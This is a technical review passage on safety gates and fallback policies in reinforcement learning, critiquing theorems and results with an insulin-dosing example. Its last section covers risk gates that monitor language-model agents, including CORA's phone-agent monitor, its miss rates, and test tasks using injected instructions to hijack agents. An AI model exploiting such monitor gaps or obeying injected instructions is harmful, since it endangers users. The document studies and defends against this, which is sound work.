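However, the argument can fail when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the limit is an average of one low reading a day. At noon the device considers a dose whose effect depends on whether the patient takes the bus home or walks, which are equally likely. Switching to the fallback after the dose would lead to 0 low readings if the patient takes the bus and an average of 1.9 if the patient walks. The overall average is 0.95, so the dose passes. If the patient takes the bus, the device still has its whole allowance in the evening and can take an action with an expected 0.99 low readings. If the patient walks, the fallback takes over and the average is 1.9. The average over both cases is 1.445, which is above the limit of 1.

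The mistake is in step 3, which averages the fallback's cost over all outcomes of the previous action. The handover happens only after bad outcomes, while good ones free up allowance that the learned policy can use. The theorem as stated can therefore fail when outcomes are random, as the paper assumes. Keeping the fallback in charge prevents the learned policy from using this extra allowance after the handover, but not before it. A stricter test would restore the guarantee by requiring the fallback's cost to fit within the remaining allowance after every possible outcome instead of on average.

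Even a correct limit d on expected cost keeps violations rare only if d is small. With d = 0.05, the chance of any violation is at most 5%, because that chance cannot exceed the expected number of violations. SOOPER's theory also discounts later costs. At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a low reading at the end of the day would count less than 1% as much as one at the start.

In the main test, SOOPER kept its average cost within the limit throughout training on all five simulated tasks. The developers trained each fallback in a simulator with slightly wrong physics and then let the algorithm learn under the correct physics, with five random seeds per task. They usually averaged the cost over 128 runs. The average also stayed within the limit when they added random errors of up to a quarter of the maximum control signal, a type of noise that the theory does not cover. The problem with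 lucky runs apparently had little effect here, perhaps because the pessimistic estimates left some margin.

SOOPER also learned on a real remote-controlled car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres while making 60 decisions a second. Over five repetitions, SOOPER's reward rose to about twice that of the fallback, and the average cost stayed within the limit.

### Changing the allowance during use

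Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep a similar balance but let the user choose the limit after training. Their method, CAPS, learns from recorded data alone. It trains one policy to maximise reward, one to minimise cost and, optionally, several in between. At each step:

1. Every policy proposes an action.
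2. CAPS keeps those for which the cost so far plus the estimated future cost is within the limit. The estimate assumes that the cost-minimising policy takes over after the action.
3. Of these, it takes the action with the highest estimated reward.
4. If none qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest estimated cost.

If the limit is 20 and the cost so far is 12, an action's estimated future cost must be 8 or less to stay within the limit. If the two proposed actions have estimates of 15 and 30, CAPS takes the one with 15, although this will probably bring the total to 27.

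The theorem for CAPS allows for both problems described above. With perfect cost estimates, the expected future cost is at most

max(remaining allowance, lowest achievable cost) + (steps left) × v

The maximum covers states in which no policy can stay within the allowance. The second term covers chance, and v is the largest difference that chance can make to the lowest achievable future cost after a single action. In the example with the noon dose, v is 1.9. If chance makes no difference, v is zero and the limit holds whenever it is achievable. Even a v of 0.05 adds 50 over 1,000 steps, far more than a limit of 20.

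Chemingui and colleagues tested CAPS on 38 driving, navigation and movement tasks from a benchmark for learning from recorded data. They combined it with two existing learning algorithms, IQL and SAC+BC, and used three cost limits, three random seeds and 20 runs for each task. The average cost was within the limit on 34 tasks with IQL and on 30 with SAC+BC. It was within the limit on 19 tasks with CDT, the best competing method and the only competitor that can adapt to a new limit without retraining.

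These averages combine all three limits, so a task can count as safe even if CAPS exceeded the strictest one. Another comparison reports each limit separately. The higher number in each pair is for the harder group of tasks.

| Cost limit | Tasks within the limit: CAPS with IQL | CAPS with SAC+BC | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 10 | 18 of 38 | 15 | 11 |
| 10 or 20 | 28 | 24 | 16 |
| 20 or 40 | 33 | 32 | 20 |
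| 40 or 80 | 33 | 35 | 25 |

CAPS did better than CDT at every limit, but it failed on more than half the tasks at the strictest one. This is a concern for insulin dosing, where the acceptable number of violations is much lower. CAPS estimates costs from training data without SOOPER's allowance for uncertainty, and an error of 5 matters far more when the limit is 5 than when it is 40. The cost-minimising policy may also be unable to meet the strictest limits on some tasks.

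### Dividing the risk in advance

A designer can avoid the problem with lucky runs by fixing each decision's share of the risk before the run starts, so that a good outcome never increases the risk allowed at the next decision. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) takes this approach and limits the probability of any violation during the run.

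The method needs a simple backup controller and a safe region that the controller never leaves once it is inside, whatever disturbances occur within known bounds. For a pole balancing on a cart, the region contains states where the pole is nearly upright and moving slowly. The learned policy may leave the region, as long as the backup can probably return to it. Before each action, the shield makes the following check:

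1. A Gaussian process model predicts the state after the proposed action and after each of the next N steps under the backup controller. Each prediction is a range of states.
2. If all the ranges lie within the safety constraints and the last one lies inside the region, the learned policy acts.
3. Otherwise the backup acts. The learned policy can resume as soon as one of its actions passes again.

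Let R be the largest acceptable risk for the run, and let r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on be the shares of R given to the individual decisions. By the first theorem, if the run starts inside the region and the shares add up to R, the probability of any violation is at most R. The backup's risk is zero at the start. It can rise only when the learned policy acts, and then by at most that decision's share.

For a run without a fixed end, the shares have to shrink. One valid sequence is

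rₜ = 6R / (π²(t + 1)²)

With R = 0.05, the first decision gets a share of 0.03, the hundredth gets 0.000003, and the last decision of the first day gets about 0.0000001. An insulin device would soon have to withhold nearly every dose that carries any risk, so setting a new limit for each day makes more sense.

A second theorem connects the predicted ranges to these shares. It assumes that the system changes smoothly, that the model's uncertainty is well calibrated with probability at least 1 − δ, and that the predictions are close enough to normal distributions. Goodall tested the last assumption on predictions for an obstacle task. They passed at most of the early steps but failed at every step from the 12th through the 20th, the final step.

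The proof also does not add up the small risks within each check. Each range can miss the true state with probability rₜ, and a check that looks 20 steps ahead relies on 20 predicted ranges. If their errors do not overlap, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 20 times rₜ. For a share of 0.0001 and a run of 200 steps, the proven limit on the run's risk would be 40% instead of 2%. The actual risk is probably much lower, because few of the predicted ranges come close to a constraint, but a designer who wants the stated guarantee should divide each share among the steps of the check.

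Calculating the ranges directly is faster than estimating risk by simulation. To show with 99% confidence that an action's risk is at most 0.0001, the shield would need to simulate about 46,000 futures at each decision. In a timing test on the balancing task, looking 20 steps ahead, the direct calculation took 1.7 seconds, while sampling only 5,000 futures took 36 seconds.

### Perfect safety, with an idle learner

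Goodall tested the shield on ten simulated tasks, with five training runs for each. For four of the tasks, the table gives the average return, followed by the share of runs without a violation at the end of training. DMPS, another shield, was given the exact dynamics and tested on an easier version of each task, without noise. CPO again limits only the average cost.

| Task | Gaussian process shield | DMPS | CPO | Guaranteed share |
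|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, moving at a target speed | 30.7; 100% | 65.1; 100% | 152.0; 98% | 98% |
| Car in a valley | 91.3; 100% | 81.2; 100% | −30.4; 99.5% | 90% |
| Obstacle in the path | 22.9; 100% | 20.2; 100% | 15.3; 93.9% | 98% |
| Hopping robot | 1,000; 100% | 1,000; 100% | 1,005; 97.6% | 90% |

The shield had no violations at the end of training on any of the ten tasks. On seven of them, it also had or tied for the highest return among the methods that were always safe. This is a good result for a method that has to learn the dynamics, although it starts with a backup controller and a safe region that CPO lacks. The paper reports temporary violations early in training, before the model was well calibrated. The shield therefore does not protect the system while its model is least reliable, unless the designer first collects data some other way.

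The result for the hopping robot shows how much the shield depends on the backup. The robot's safe region was so small that the backup could hardly ever be guaranteed to return to it, so the shield intervened at every step and the learned policy never acted. The robot collected the full reward for staying upright but did not hop.

That region was also established with less certainty than the theorem requires. Goodall found it by testing progressively larger candidates with 256 simulated runs each. Even if the backup stayed inside in all 256 runs, its risk of leaving could still be 1.2%, more than a hundred times a single decision's share of the allowed risk.

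### A fallback that is itself learned

Many systems have no trusted backup controller, so designers train one. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains a task policy for reward and a separate fallback that minimises the chance of ever violating the safety rule. The task policy may take an action only if handing control to the fallback at the next step would keep the chance of a later violation below that decision's share of the risk. The rule can also refer to past events. In a submarine video game, for example, the player has to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, so the program includes the countdown in the current state.

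The method has three versions. One knows the exact transition probabilities, one estimates them by counting, and one learns the fallback's risk directly from experience. For the counting version, the number of visits that the theorem requires to each combination of state and action is of the order

(H/e)² × number of states

where H is how far ahead the system has to look and e is the tolerated error, which has to be smaller than the decision's share. For the insulin device, an hour's look-ahead gives H = 20. With 3,000 states and an error of 0.0001, each combination would need about 10¹⁴ visits. This is a sufficient number and not a minimum, but it shows how far the formal guarantee is from practical use when a run contains hundreds of decisions.

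The main safety theorem states that the risk of the run is at most R if two conditions hold. The fallback's risk at the start must be below R, and the shares of all decisions must add up to at most R. These conditions are not enough, because a fallback that is allowed some risk uses up part of the limit too. Suppose R = 0.05 and there are two decisions with a share of 0.025 each. The patient's glucose is already falling at the first one, so the fallback has a 4% chance of an immediate violation. The task policy's dose is at least as risky and fails the check, so the fallback acts. If the patient gets through, glucose is steady at the second decision, and the task policy takes a dose with a risk of 0.024, which passes. The risk of the run is

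0.04 + 0.96 × 0.024 ≈ 0.063

This exceeds the limit even though both conditions hold and every estimate is exact. The correct limit is the fallback's initial risk plus the sum of the shares. Here, the designer would have to set aside 0.04 for the fallback and divide the remaining 0.01 between the decisions.

Equal shares are usually too cautious, so in practice Goodall and Belardinelli use a running balance. After each step, they subtract only the risk of an immediate violation and carry the rest forward. This avoids counting the same future risk at every decision, but it brings back the problem with lucky runs. Suppose the remaining balance is 0.05 and an action leads with equal probability to a state where the fallback's risk is 0 or one where it is 0.098. The average risk is 0.049, so the action is allowed. If the run reaches the first state, the task policy can then take on almost 0.05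 of risk, which raises the overall risk to about 0.074, above the original balance of 0.05.

An earlier method, ProbShield, solves this problem by giving each possible next state its own allowance in advance, so that the average stays within the limit. But the policy then has to choose these allowances along with its action, which makes learning harder. RECREG earned a higher return than ProbShield on each of four small tasks with known transition probabilities. Each method missed the required safety level on one task. RECREG completed 95.1% of runs safely on a task that required 96%, and ProbShield completed 98.5% safely on one that required 99%. Both shortfalls are within the reported margin of error, so they do not show whether RECREG's running balance caused its violations.

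On a larger set of small tasks, with ten random seeds each, the learned versions of RECREG met the safety requirement in almost all cases. The exceptions were mostly tasks with many states, where the estimates were less accurate or the agent had explored too little.

### What the fallback must guarantee

A fallback does not have to be the safest policy possible, but the designer has to know how safe it is. If the fallback is poor and the gate estimates its risk correctly, the gate rejects more actions and the run stays within its limit, as happened with the hopping robot. If the gate underestimates the fallback's risk, the gate lets the learned policy continue until the fallback can no longer recover the system safely. This is a particular danger when the fallback is also learned, because it takes over in states it would not have reached by itself, and the training data may contain few of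 them.

The fallback also has to be safe enough at the start of the run, as SOOPER and the Gaussian process shield both assume. This assumption fails if a patient switches on the insulin device shortly after injecting too much insulin by hand. Even the least risky action can then have a risk above τ at the first decision, in which case no gate can keep the risk within the limit. The device can still choose the least harmful action, but it should also raise an alarm so that the patient can eat sugar, which the device cannot supply.

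Finally, a fallback has to remain safe for as long as it might be in control. Giving no insulin works as a fallback for a few hours, but a patient with type 1 diabetes cannot go without it indefinitely. The theory counts only low glucose as a safety violation, so a gate could classify this fallback as perfectly safe while the patient became dangerously ill from high glucose. A better fallback would return to a cautious basic dose once the danger of low glucose had passed, and the designer would also have to count very high glucose as a violation.

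## What does gating cost in long-run performance?

A gate does not reduce long-run reward if the best policy would never propose an action that the gate blocks. Otherwise, the loss can have three parts: reward that any safe policy must give up, reward lost because this particular gate blocks actions unnecessarily, and reward lost because the policy learned without the gate. The theorem on agreement and intervention measures none of these, because its comparison policy already takes safety into account.

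### The benchmark behind "unconstrained"

Liu and colleagues define the value of a dose as

Q(a) = expected reward now − λ · (ρ̂(a) − τ) + discounted value of the best admissible dose at the next decision

The unconstrained policy picks the dose with the highest Q(a), whether or not that dose is admissible. Q(a) includes a penalty of λ for each unit of estimated risk above τ. It is calculated with the gate applied from the next decision onwards, so the policy ignores the gate for only one decision.

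Suppose a robot has 20 steps to reach a goal worth 10 points and loses 1 point for each step. It can walk to a ramp and cross it, which takes 2 steps in total, or take a 6-step detour. The robot has a 30% chance of slipping on the ramp. A slip counts as a violation but does not change the reward, and no other action is risky. With τ = 0.10, the gate therefore blocks the crossing.

A policy that ignores safety throughout heads for the ramp, which earns 10 − 2 = 8 points, while the detour earns 10 − 6 = 4. Without the risk penalty, the theorem's unconstrained policy takes the detour, because its values are calculated on the assumption that the gate will refuse the ramp. The gate allows the detour, so the gated policy takes it too. The robot still earns 4 points less than it would by ignoring safety.

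The result is much worse if the designer adds the gate only after training the robot. The robot walks to the foot of the ramp, where the gate blocks the crossing. Of the remaining actions, waiting has the highest value, because the robot's learned values assume that it will cross one step later. It keeps trying to cross and then waiting until its time runs out.

| Training | Gate in use | What the robot does | Points |
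|---|---|---|---|
| Without the gate | No | Crosses the ramp | 8 |
| Without the gate | Yes | Waits at the ramp | −20 |
| With the gate | Yes | Takes the detour | 4 |

Safety accounts for 4 of the 28 points lost in the second row. The other 24 are lost because the policy ignores its gate. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) mentions a related problem from control engineering called chattering, in which a controller keeps attempting unsafe actions, the filter keeps overriding them, and the system swings back and forth. The values of Liu and colleagues avoid this problem in principle because they already include the effect of later refusals.

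### Three sources of error in the values

Those values are themselves approximations. Liu and colleagues compare them with an ideal value function that uses the patient's whole history and the true risk. Let H be 1 / (1 − discount factor), which is roughly the number of future steps that matter. Their Proposition 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error is at most

H² · L · Cγ^W + H · |λ − λ*| + H · λ* · ε

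- The first term comes from using only the last W readings. Cγ^W is the forgetting term from the discussion of the error bound, and L limits how fast the reward can change with the patient's condition.
- The second comes from charging the wrong price for risk, where λ* is the ideal price.
- The third comes from errors in the risk estimate.

An error made at every step adds up over about H steps. The first term has a second factor of H because missing history also distorts the forecast of later rewards.

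With a discount factor of 0.99, H is 100. If L, C and λ* are all 1, the price is off by 0.1, ε is 0.043, and the influence of the past halves every hour, the three terms are about 7,600, 10 and 4.3. When each reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy can have a value above 100, so the bound is uninformative. Reducing the first term to 1 would take a record of about 13 hours instead of 24 minutes.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the values approach the ideal as the length of the record and the amount of data grow. The second term does not shrink with either, and they set λ by hand. When they varied λ from 0 to 1, reward and safety cost neither rose nor fell steadily, and setting λ between 0.05 and 0.20 gave some of the best combinations of the two.

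The proof also has two gaps. It treats the ideal value function as if it included a risk penalty, but that function's definition has none. Even with λ = λ* and a perfect risk estimate, the two versions can differ, because a dose without risk earns a bonus of λ · τ at every step only in the version with the penalty.

The second gap matters more for a gate because a small error in the estimated risk can remove the best dose from the admissible set. Suppose the same situation recurs at every step, and a dose with a true risk of 0.249 earns 0.5 more reward per step than any other. If its estimated risk is 0.251 and τ is 0.25, the gate always excludes it, which loses 50 in reward over 100 steps. The third term accounts for only 100 × 1 × 0.002 = 0.2 of that loss. Proposition 1 is therefore useful for identifying where errors arise, but it does not bound the reward lost to an imprecise gate.

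### Training with a perfect filter

Oh and colleagues consider a filter that makes no mistakes. They require that the system never enter a failure state, with probability 1. Since failure can become unavoidable before it occurs, they use the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid it forever. An action is safe if every state it could lead to is in that set.

A *perfect filter* leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every other action with a safe one. The theorem states that a policy trained with such a filter in place, and then used with the same filter, can reach the return of the best safe policy. The argument has four steps:

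1. The run starts inside the set, and the filter never lets it leave, so every run is safe, including those during training.
2. From the policy's point of view, the filter is part of the environment. That environment has fixed rules and bounded rewards, so a learning algorithm that converges in ordinary environments of this kind also converges here.
3. The policy can propose anything, but only safe actions reach the real system, and it can obtain any safe action by proposing it. Choosing the best proposal is therefore the same problem as choosing the best safe action, and both have the same highest possible return.
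4. If training comes within 0.5 points of that return, the policy and filter together come within 0.5 points of the best safe policy.

In the robot example, this is the difference between waiting at the ramp and taking the detour. The theorem does not guarantee that the robot earns the 8 points for crossing.

The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The system must start inside the safe set, its behaviour must not change over time, and the learner must explore enough for its algorithm to converge. The policy must also have access to the full state, which the insulin device lacks. If every action carries some chance of eventual failure, however small, the safe set is empty and the theorem provides no guarantee. This is probably true of insulin, since a patient might start to exercise hard after any dose.

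Steps 3 and 4 work even with an imperfect filter. They apply to any fixed gate that always admits at least one action and leaves the actions it admits unchanged, as long as the policy observes everything that affects the outcome. Training with the gate then leads to the best policy the gate permits, so that policy's performance depends on which actions the gate forbids.

### The Safety Gymnasium tests

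Oh and colleagues tested two learned filters on a simulated car, in variants of the two navigation tasks that Liu and colleagues used. In the Goal task, the car must reach a fixed goal while avoiding four pillars. In the Circle task, a square wall surrounds the circle. Touching a pillar or crossing the wall is a violation. They used five random seeds and trained each policy for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

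The first filter simulates the proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of a fallback policy, and allows the action if the car can come to a safe stop. No run with this filter had any violations. The second filter uses a learned estimate of whether the car can stay safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with either unfiltered method, CPO (which limits average cost) or SAC (a standard learning algorithm).

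The filtered policies achieved returns at least as high as both alternatives. On the Circle task, the simulating filter also sped up learning and raised the final return, probably because the car wasted less time hitting the wall. The effect was smaller on the Goal task, where the shortest path often avoids the pillars.

These results support the claim that a filter need not hold back learning, but they do not show that safety has no drawbacks. The SAC runs ended at the first violation, which cut off all later reward, so the SAC policy was also strongly penalized for being unsafe. The comparison also leaves out the resources the filter requires. Training the fallback policy took 2 million steps, 13 to 20 times as many as training the car to do its task, and the first filter needs a simulator at every decision.

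### When the filter is too strict or too lenient

A simpler system makes it possible to measure how much an inaccurate filter reduces performance. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) controlled an object that moves along a line and has to stay within 1 unit of the centre. The reward is highest 2 units from the centre, so safety and reward conflict. The best safe controller can be calculated exactly, so the other controllers can be compared with it.

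FAITH trains a critic to estimate the worst harm that could follow an action if all later actions were as safe as possible. A second network learns the smallest change to a proposed action that brings this estimate within the limit. With this filter in place, the task policy then learns from reward alone. Zhang and colleagues justify this design with the theorem of Oh and colleagues, but point out that the theorem gives no guarantee for a filter that is only approximately right.

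| Controller | Return | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best safe controller | −219.4 | 100% |
| Policy trained with an exact filter | −219.4 | 100% |
| FAITH | −220.6 | 100% |
| FAITH, with the policy trained without the filter | −230.5 | 97.5% |
| Policy trained with a simplified filter, strict setting | −241.4 | 99.95% |
| Policy trained with a simplified filter, lenient setting | −187.5 | 0% |

The second row matches the theorem almost exactly, and the learned filter lowers return by only about one point more. The simplified filter leaves out the limit on how hard the object can brake. On its strict setting, return drops by 22 points and the filter is still slightly less safe than FAITH. On its lenient setting, return is 32 points higher than with the best safe controller, but every run is unsafe. A high return after gating can therefore mean that the filter is allowing unsafe behavior.

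On a car task similar to the one above, training without the filter cut the average return from 19.20 to 8.96 and the share of safe runs from 100% to 98.4%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a policy unaware of the filter proposes more unsafe actions, which fill the data the filter learns from. They trained each version only three times, and returns varied a lot without the filter, but a drop of more than half is large enough to take seriously.

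Zhang and colleagues also trained a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints to walk without entering protected areas. Without a filter, 80.4% of runs were safe, compared with 99.95% with FAITH, and the robot kept 97% of the return with FAITH. The simplified filter reached the same safety on its strictest setting but kept only 86%. This difference combines the effect of the filter with the effect of training, because they added the simplified filter to a finished walking policy but trained FAITH's policy with its filter.

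When the robot was pushed at the start of each run, FAITH's return was 80, compared with 116 for the simplified filter on its strictest setting. FAITH kept 85.5% of runs safe and the simplified filter kept 84.5% safe, a difference small enough to be chance. The robot had learned to fall away from the protected area when it could not stay upright safely, and whether that justifies the lower return depends on who is in that area.

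### A bound for imperfect gates

An earlier result explains why some strict gates reduce long-run performance a lot and others barely reduce it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) presented SAILR, a method whose gate intervenes when the estimated risk of a proposed action exceeds that of a backup policy by more than a margin η. During training, the learner treats an intervention as the end of the run, with a penalty of 1.

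Let P be the probability that the best policy would trigger the gate, with later interventions counting for less. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the trained policy falls short of the best one by at most

2 · H · P + training shortfall

The training shortfall is how far the learner is from the best possible result under the modified rules. The proof compares the two policies under those rules:

1. An intervention costs the best policy at most its remaining reward, which is no more than H, plus the penalty of 1. Its value therefore falls by at most (H + 1) · P, which is no more than 2 · H · P.
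2. The trained policy does at least as well as that under the same rules, apart from the training shortfall.
3. Removing the penalty can only raise the trained policy's value.

With H = 100 and P = 1%, the loss is at most 2 points out of a possible 100, plus the training shortfall. With P = 10% it is at most 20 plus the shortfall, and from 50% upwards the bound is uninformative. A gate can refuse thousands of actions without reducing the return, as long as it doesn't block the best policy's own actions.

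The safety bound tolerates less error. The trained policy's risk over a run is at most the sum of the backup policy's estimated risk, H · η, the training shortfall and an allowance for estimation error. When H is 100, a margin η of 0.0001 adds 0.01 to the bound. If the estimates differ by up to ε from a suitable cautious estimate, the allowance is about 2 · H · ε. That is 0.02 for an ε of 0.0001, but 8.6 for the 0.043 from the worked example, which makes the bound uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

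Wagener and colleagues also prove that, among the safest gates with no margin, the one based on the lowest achievable risk leaves the learner the most room to explore. In practice, this means the same as the "largest set" in Oh and colleagues' theorem. A better fallback makes more actions safe to try, so it can raise performance as well as safety.

### Learning from overridden actions

Training with the gate in place also causes a problem for PPO and similar algorithms, which make an action more likely if it led to a better result than expected. Their updates rely on the assumption that the policy being trained chose the action, which is false when the gate replaced that policy's choice.

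Suppose the insulin policy proposes a small dose while glucose is falling, but the gate gives none. If the training record lists "no dose" as the policy's own choice and glucose recovers, the update pushes the policy towards imitating the gate. If glucose drops too low anyway, the update pushes the policy away from giving no dose, even though a small dose would have been worse.

In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) correct this for a robot that hands control to a fixed recovery policy whenever it leaves a safe region. Their update skips the steps that the recovery policy controlled but still credits the rewards from those steps to the robot's earlier actions, so a low-reward recovery counts against the actions that led to it. They prove that the basic form of this update is unbiased for the return of the robot and recovery policy together. The recovery policy's choices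 do not depend on the parameters being trained, so the terms for those choices drop out when the return is differentiated.

FAITH instead records the action that the policy proposed and treats the filter as part of the environment. Daneshmand and colleagues think this kind of relabelling biases updates like PPO's. It should not bias the basic update. If the recovery policy takes over whatever the robot proposes, the proposal has no effect on the result and adds only noise, which averages out.

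The experiments compared the full method with ordinary PPO on three simulated walking robots, with ten seeds each. The last row of the table also includes falls during the recovery policy's training.

| | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls during training, PPO | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Falls during training, SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |
| Reduction | 255 times | 43 times | 21 times |
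| Reduction with recovery training included | 21 times | 2.0 times | 2.8 times |

SafeExplorer matched or exceeded PPO's final reward on all three. The last row is the fairer measure for a designer who has no recovery policy yet, although several projects could train one and share it.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from removing the bias. A version with the biased update had 3.4 to 11 times as many falls as the full method, but its reward was competitive or higher on two of the three robots. When Daneshmand and colleagues corrected only the update, reward on HalfCheetah was the lowest of any version. The full method also calculates the value of each recovery directly and imitates recoveries that succeeded. On Ant, where 8.7% of recoveries ended in a fall, imitation made the largest difference. A poor enough recovery policy can be worse than none, as on a fourth robot, where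 weak recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as PPO alone.

### Can the gate be removed after training?

The theorem of Oh and colleagues covers the policy and filter together, so it does not guarantee that the policy is safe by itself. The policy may come to rely on the filter's corrections, as the learner in Peng and colleagues' driving experiments could come to rely on the expert. SAILR addresses this problem by penalizing interventions, and its two bounds apply to the trained policy without the gate.

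Daneshmand and colleagues tested their policies with the recovery policy switched off. On Ant, the reward was 3,124, compared with 299 for PPO, and the robot fell about a tenth as often. On Go1, the reward was lower than with recovery available, and the recovery policy was still in control for about 5% of steps at the end of training. They recommend keeping the recovery policy as a permanent fallback. With a discount factor of 0.99, their bound on the difference in return with and without recovery is informative only if the robot would spend less than 1% of its time outside the safe region without recovery.

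### Tracing a loss to its cause

A designer who sees performance drop after adding a gate can find the causes by comparing policies in a simulator. Retraining with the gate in place shows how much of the loss arose because the policy was trained without it. Replacing the gate with a slower but more accurate one, and retraining again, shows how much came from the gate's errors. Any remaining loss is due to the constraint itself, and only a looser limit or a better fallback can reduce it.

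For the insulin device, the constraint itself should lower long-run performance only slightly. The reward already falls when glucose leaves its target range, so even without the gate, it discourages most of the doses that cause low glucose. The results of Liu and colleagues are consistent with this, since the gated controller kept glucose in range longer than PPO in both age groups.

Their navigation results look different, since the gated robot earned less than half of PPO's reward. An imprecise gate and too little training are likelier causes than the safety constraint, and raising τ would fix neither. Some loss would be understandable because hazards lie between the robot and its goals, but a constrained method in the OmniSafe benchmark was both safer and more rewarding than the gated robot on the goal task. The constraint therefore cannot be the reason for the loss, unless differences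 in software explain the OmniSafe result.

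## Can risk gates be used on language-model agents?

Risk gates can be used on language-model agents, and some coding agents already run behind one by default. However, the guarantees researchers have proved for such gates limit only average risk, and the gates in everyday use have published error rates but no guarantee.

A language-model agent carries out a task by writing commands, calling software tools or tapping on a screen. The proposed action corresponds to the insulin dose, and the user's request, the screen and the earlier steps correspond to the glucose record. A separate model scores the action's risk before the action takes effect.

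A language-model agent needs a different fallback. The insulin device can give the best remaining dose out of three, but a language model usually proposes one action from a practically unlimited set and assigns no values to the others. The gate can instead block the action, refer it to a person, send it back for revision or switch to a safer tool. In *Do I Need the Cloud?*, Younesi (2026) sends doubtful steps to a larger model.

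Designers also cannot get a useful bound on the risk of each individual screen without further assumptions, because hardly any two screens are identical and Barber's result rules out such a bound in that case. Those who want a guarantee therefore calibrate the threshold on average risk.

### A calibrated gate for phones

Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, built a gate for agents that operate a phone. The agent looks at a screenshot and proposes to tap, type or swipe. The gate then works in three steps:

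1. A model called the Guardian reads the user's goal, the screen, the recent steps and the proposed action, and gives a risk score between 0 and 1.
2. If the score is at most the threshold, the phone carries out the action.
3. Otherwise a second model, the Diagnostician, decides whether to abort, ask the user to confirm or make the agent reconsider.

Both models treat the user's original goal as fixed and any text on the screen only as evidence. This protects against *prompt injection*, in which a message or web page contains instructions meant to hijack the agent.

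The Guardian's score will be far too high to read as a probability of harm in ordinary phone use, because half of its training examples were harmful and the training gave those extra weight. This is not a problem for conformal risk control, which uses the score only to rank actions. With 1,075 calibration steps and a risk budget of 5%, it picks the highest threshold at which no more than 52 harmful steps would pass.

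### Which share does the budget limit?

CORA's budget limits the share of all steps, including those the gate refuses, in which the phone executes a harmful action. Feng and colleagues write that a 1% budget keeps harmful actions to 1% of autonomous actions, but that share leaves out the refused steps. The table shows three hypothetical gates that receive the same 1,000 proposed actions.

| Gate | Executed | Harmful and executed | Share of all steps | Share of executed steps |
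|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 900 | 10 | 1% | 1.1% |
| Strict | 200 | 10 | 1% | 5% |
| Very strict, with a poor score | 20 | 10 | 1% | 50% |

All three gates meet a 1% budget, although half of the steps that the last one allows are harmful. The share of allowed steps that are harmful equals the share of all steps that are both allowed and harmful, divided by the fraction of steps that the gate allows.

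If harm is rare, an agent can meet a 1% budget without a gate. When 5 in 1,000 proposed actions are harmful, executing all of them makes the harmful share 0.5%. A 1% budget is also looser than it sounds, because in tasks of 20 steps it permits an average of one harmful action every five tasks. A designer who cares about the share of executed actions that are harmful can use Learn then Test instead, as Syed and Yasaei did for silenced alarms.

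### Results for CORA

In a test of the Guardian and the threshold with a 5% budget, the phone executed 90.0% of steps, and 2.4% of all steps were both harmful and executed. In a second test, which used the Diagnostician at the same threshold, the phone executed 93.3% of steps, and harmful executed steps made up 5.7% of the total, which is over budget.

The proof counts a refused action as harmless, so it doesn't apply when the fallback can let that action through. If both tests used the same steps, the Diagnostician released an extra 3.4% of steps, nearly all of them harmful.

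Feng and colleagues also wrote 150 tasks designed to lead an agent to cause harm, through a harmful request, an injected instruction or an easy mistake. The table compares CORA with the agent it was built around, AutoGLM, without a gate.

| | No gate | CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and executed, share of all steps | 3.58% | 4.37% |
| Harmful, share of executed steps | 6.42% | 5.34% |
| Score for choosing the right response to harmful steps | 39.6 | 85.3 |

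The gate was much better at choosing between aborting, asking and reconsidering, but it did not reduce the quantity its budget limits. The harm figures need caution because the share in the second row is smaller than the share in the first for three of the eight methods in the paper's full comparison, which is impossible by definition.

In the paper, CORA has a "goal achievement rate" of 79.8%, against 44.4% without a gate. This rate is the share of steps that the phone executes, so it does not show that CORA completed more tasks. On 20 ordinary tasks where completion was measured, CORA finished 8 and an earlier AutoGLM setup finished 6, but 20 tasks are too few to show which is better.

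False alarms varied widely between datasets. In 150 harmless tasks written in the same way as the harmful ones, the gate held back only 0.42% of steps. On MobileRisk, a separate benchmark, the gate caught 76% of the risky cases but also flagged 54% of the safe ones.

### Treating a whole run as one case

Conformal risk control assumes calibration cases are exchangeable with new ones, but the steps of a task are not exchangeable. One wrong step can make the next ten harmful, and a refusal leads to screens the agent would not otherwise have reached. Feng and colleagues put all steps from one task in the same data split. This keeps near-copies of training cases out of the test set, but the steps still depend on one another.

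Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, avoid the problem by calibrating on complete runs. The steps within a run can then depend on one another in any way, as long as the runs are exchangeable. Each step gets a risk score, and the score for the run is

1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − s_T)

Steps with scores of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 give a run score of 0.316. The run score rises quickly with the number of steps. Fifty steps at 0.05 each give 0.92, so the gate may refuse a long run in which no single step looks suspicious.

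The full score is available only after the run ends, when the agent may already have deleted a file or sent a message. The method therefore suits agents that look things up and return an answer, because the system can still withhold the answer. For earlier warnings, Opoku and Banahene add an alarm that accumulates evidence after every step. Ville's inequality limits the probability of a false alarm to δ while the agent's risk is acceptable, but it does not limit the probability of missing a dangerous run.

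Their method also allows for drift, such as a change in the documents or tools an agent uses. It gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble the current ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average risk is then at most

α + L · W

where W is the remaining distance between the weighted calibration runs and the current ones, and L limits how fast risk can change with that distance. To earn this bound, the threshold's weighted calibration risk has to be below α by at least √(ln(m/δ) / 2n), where m is the number of candidate thresholds and n is the effective number of runs.

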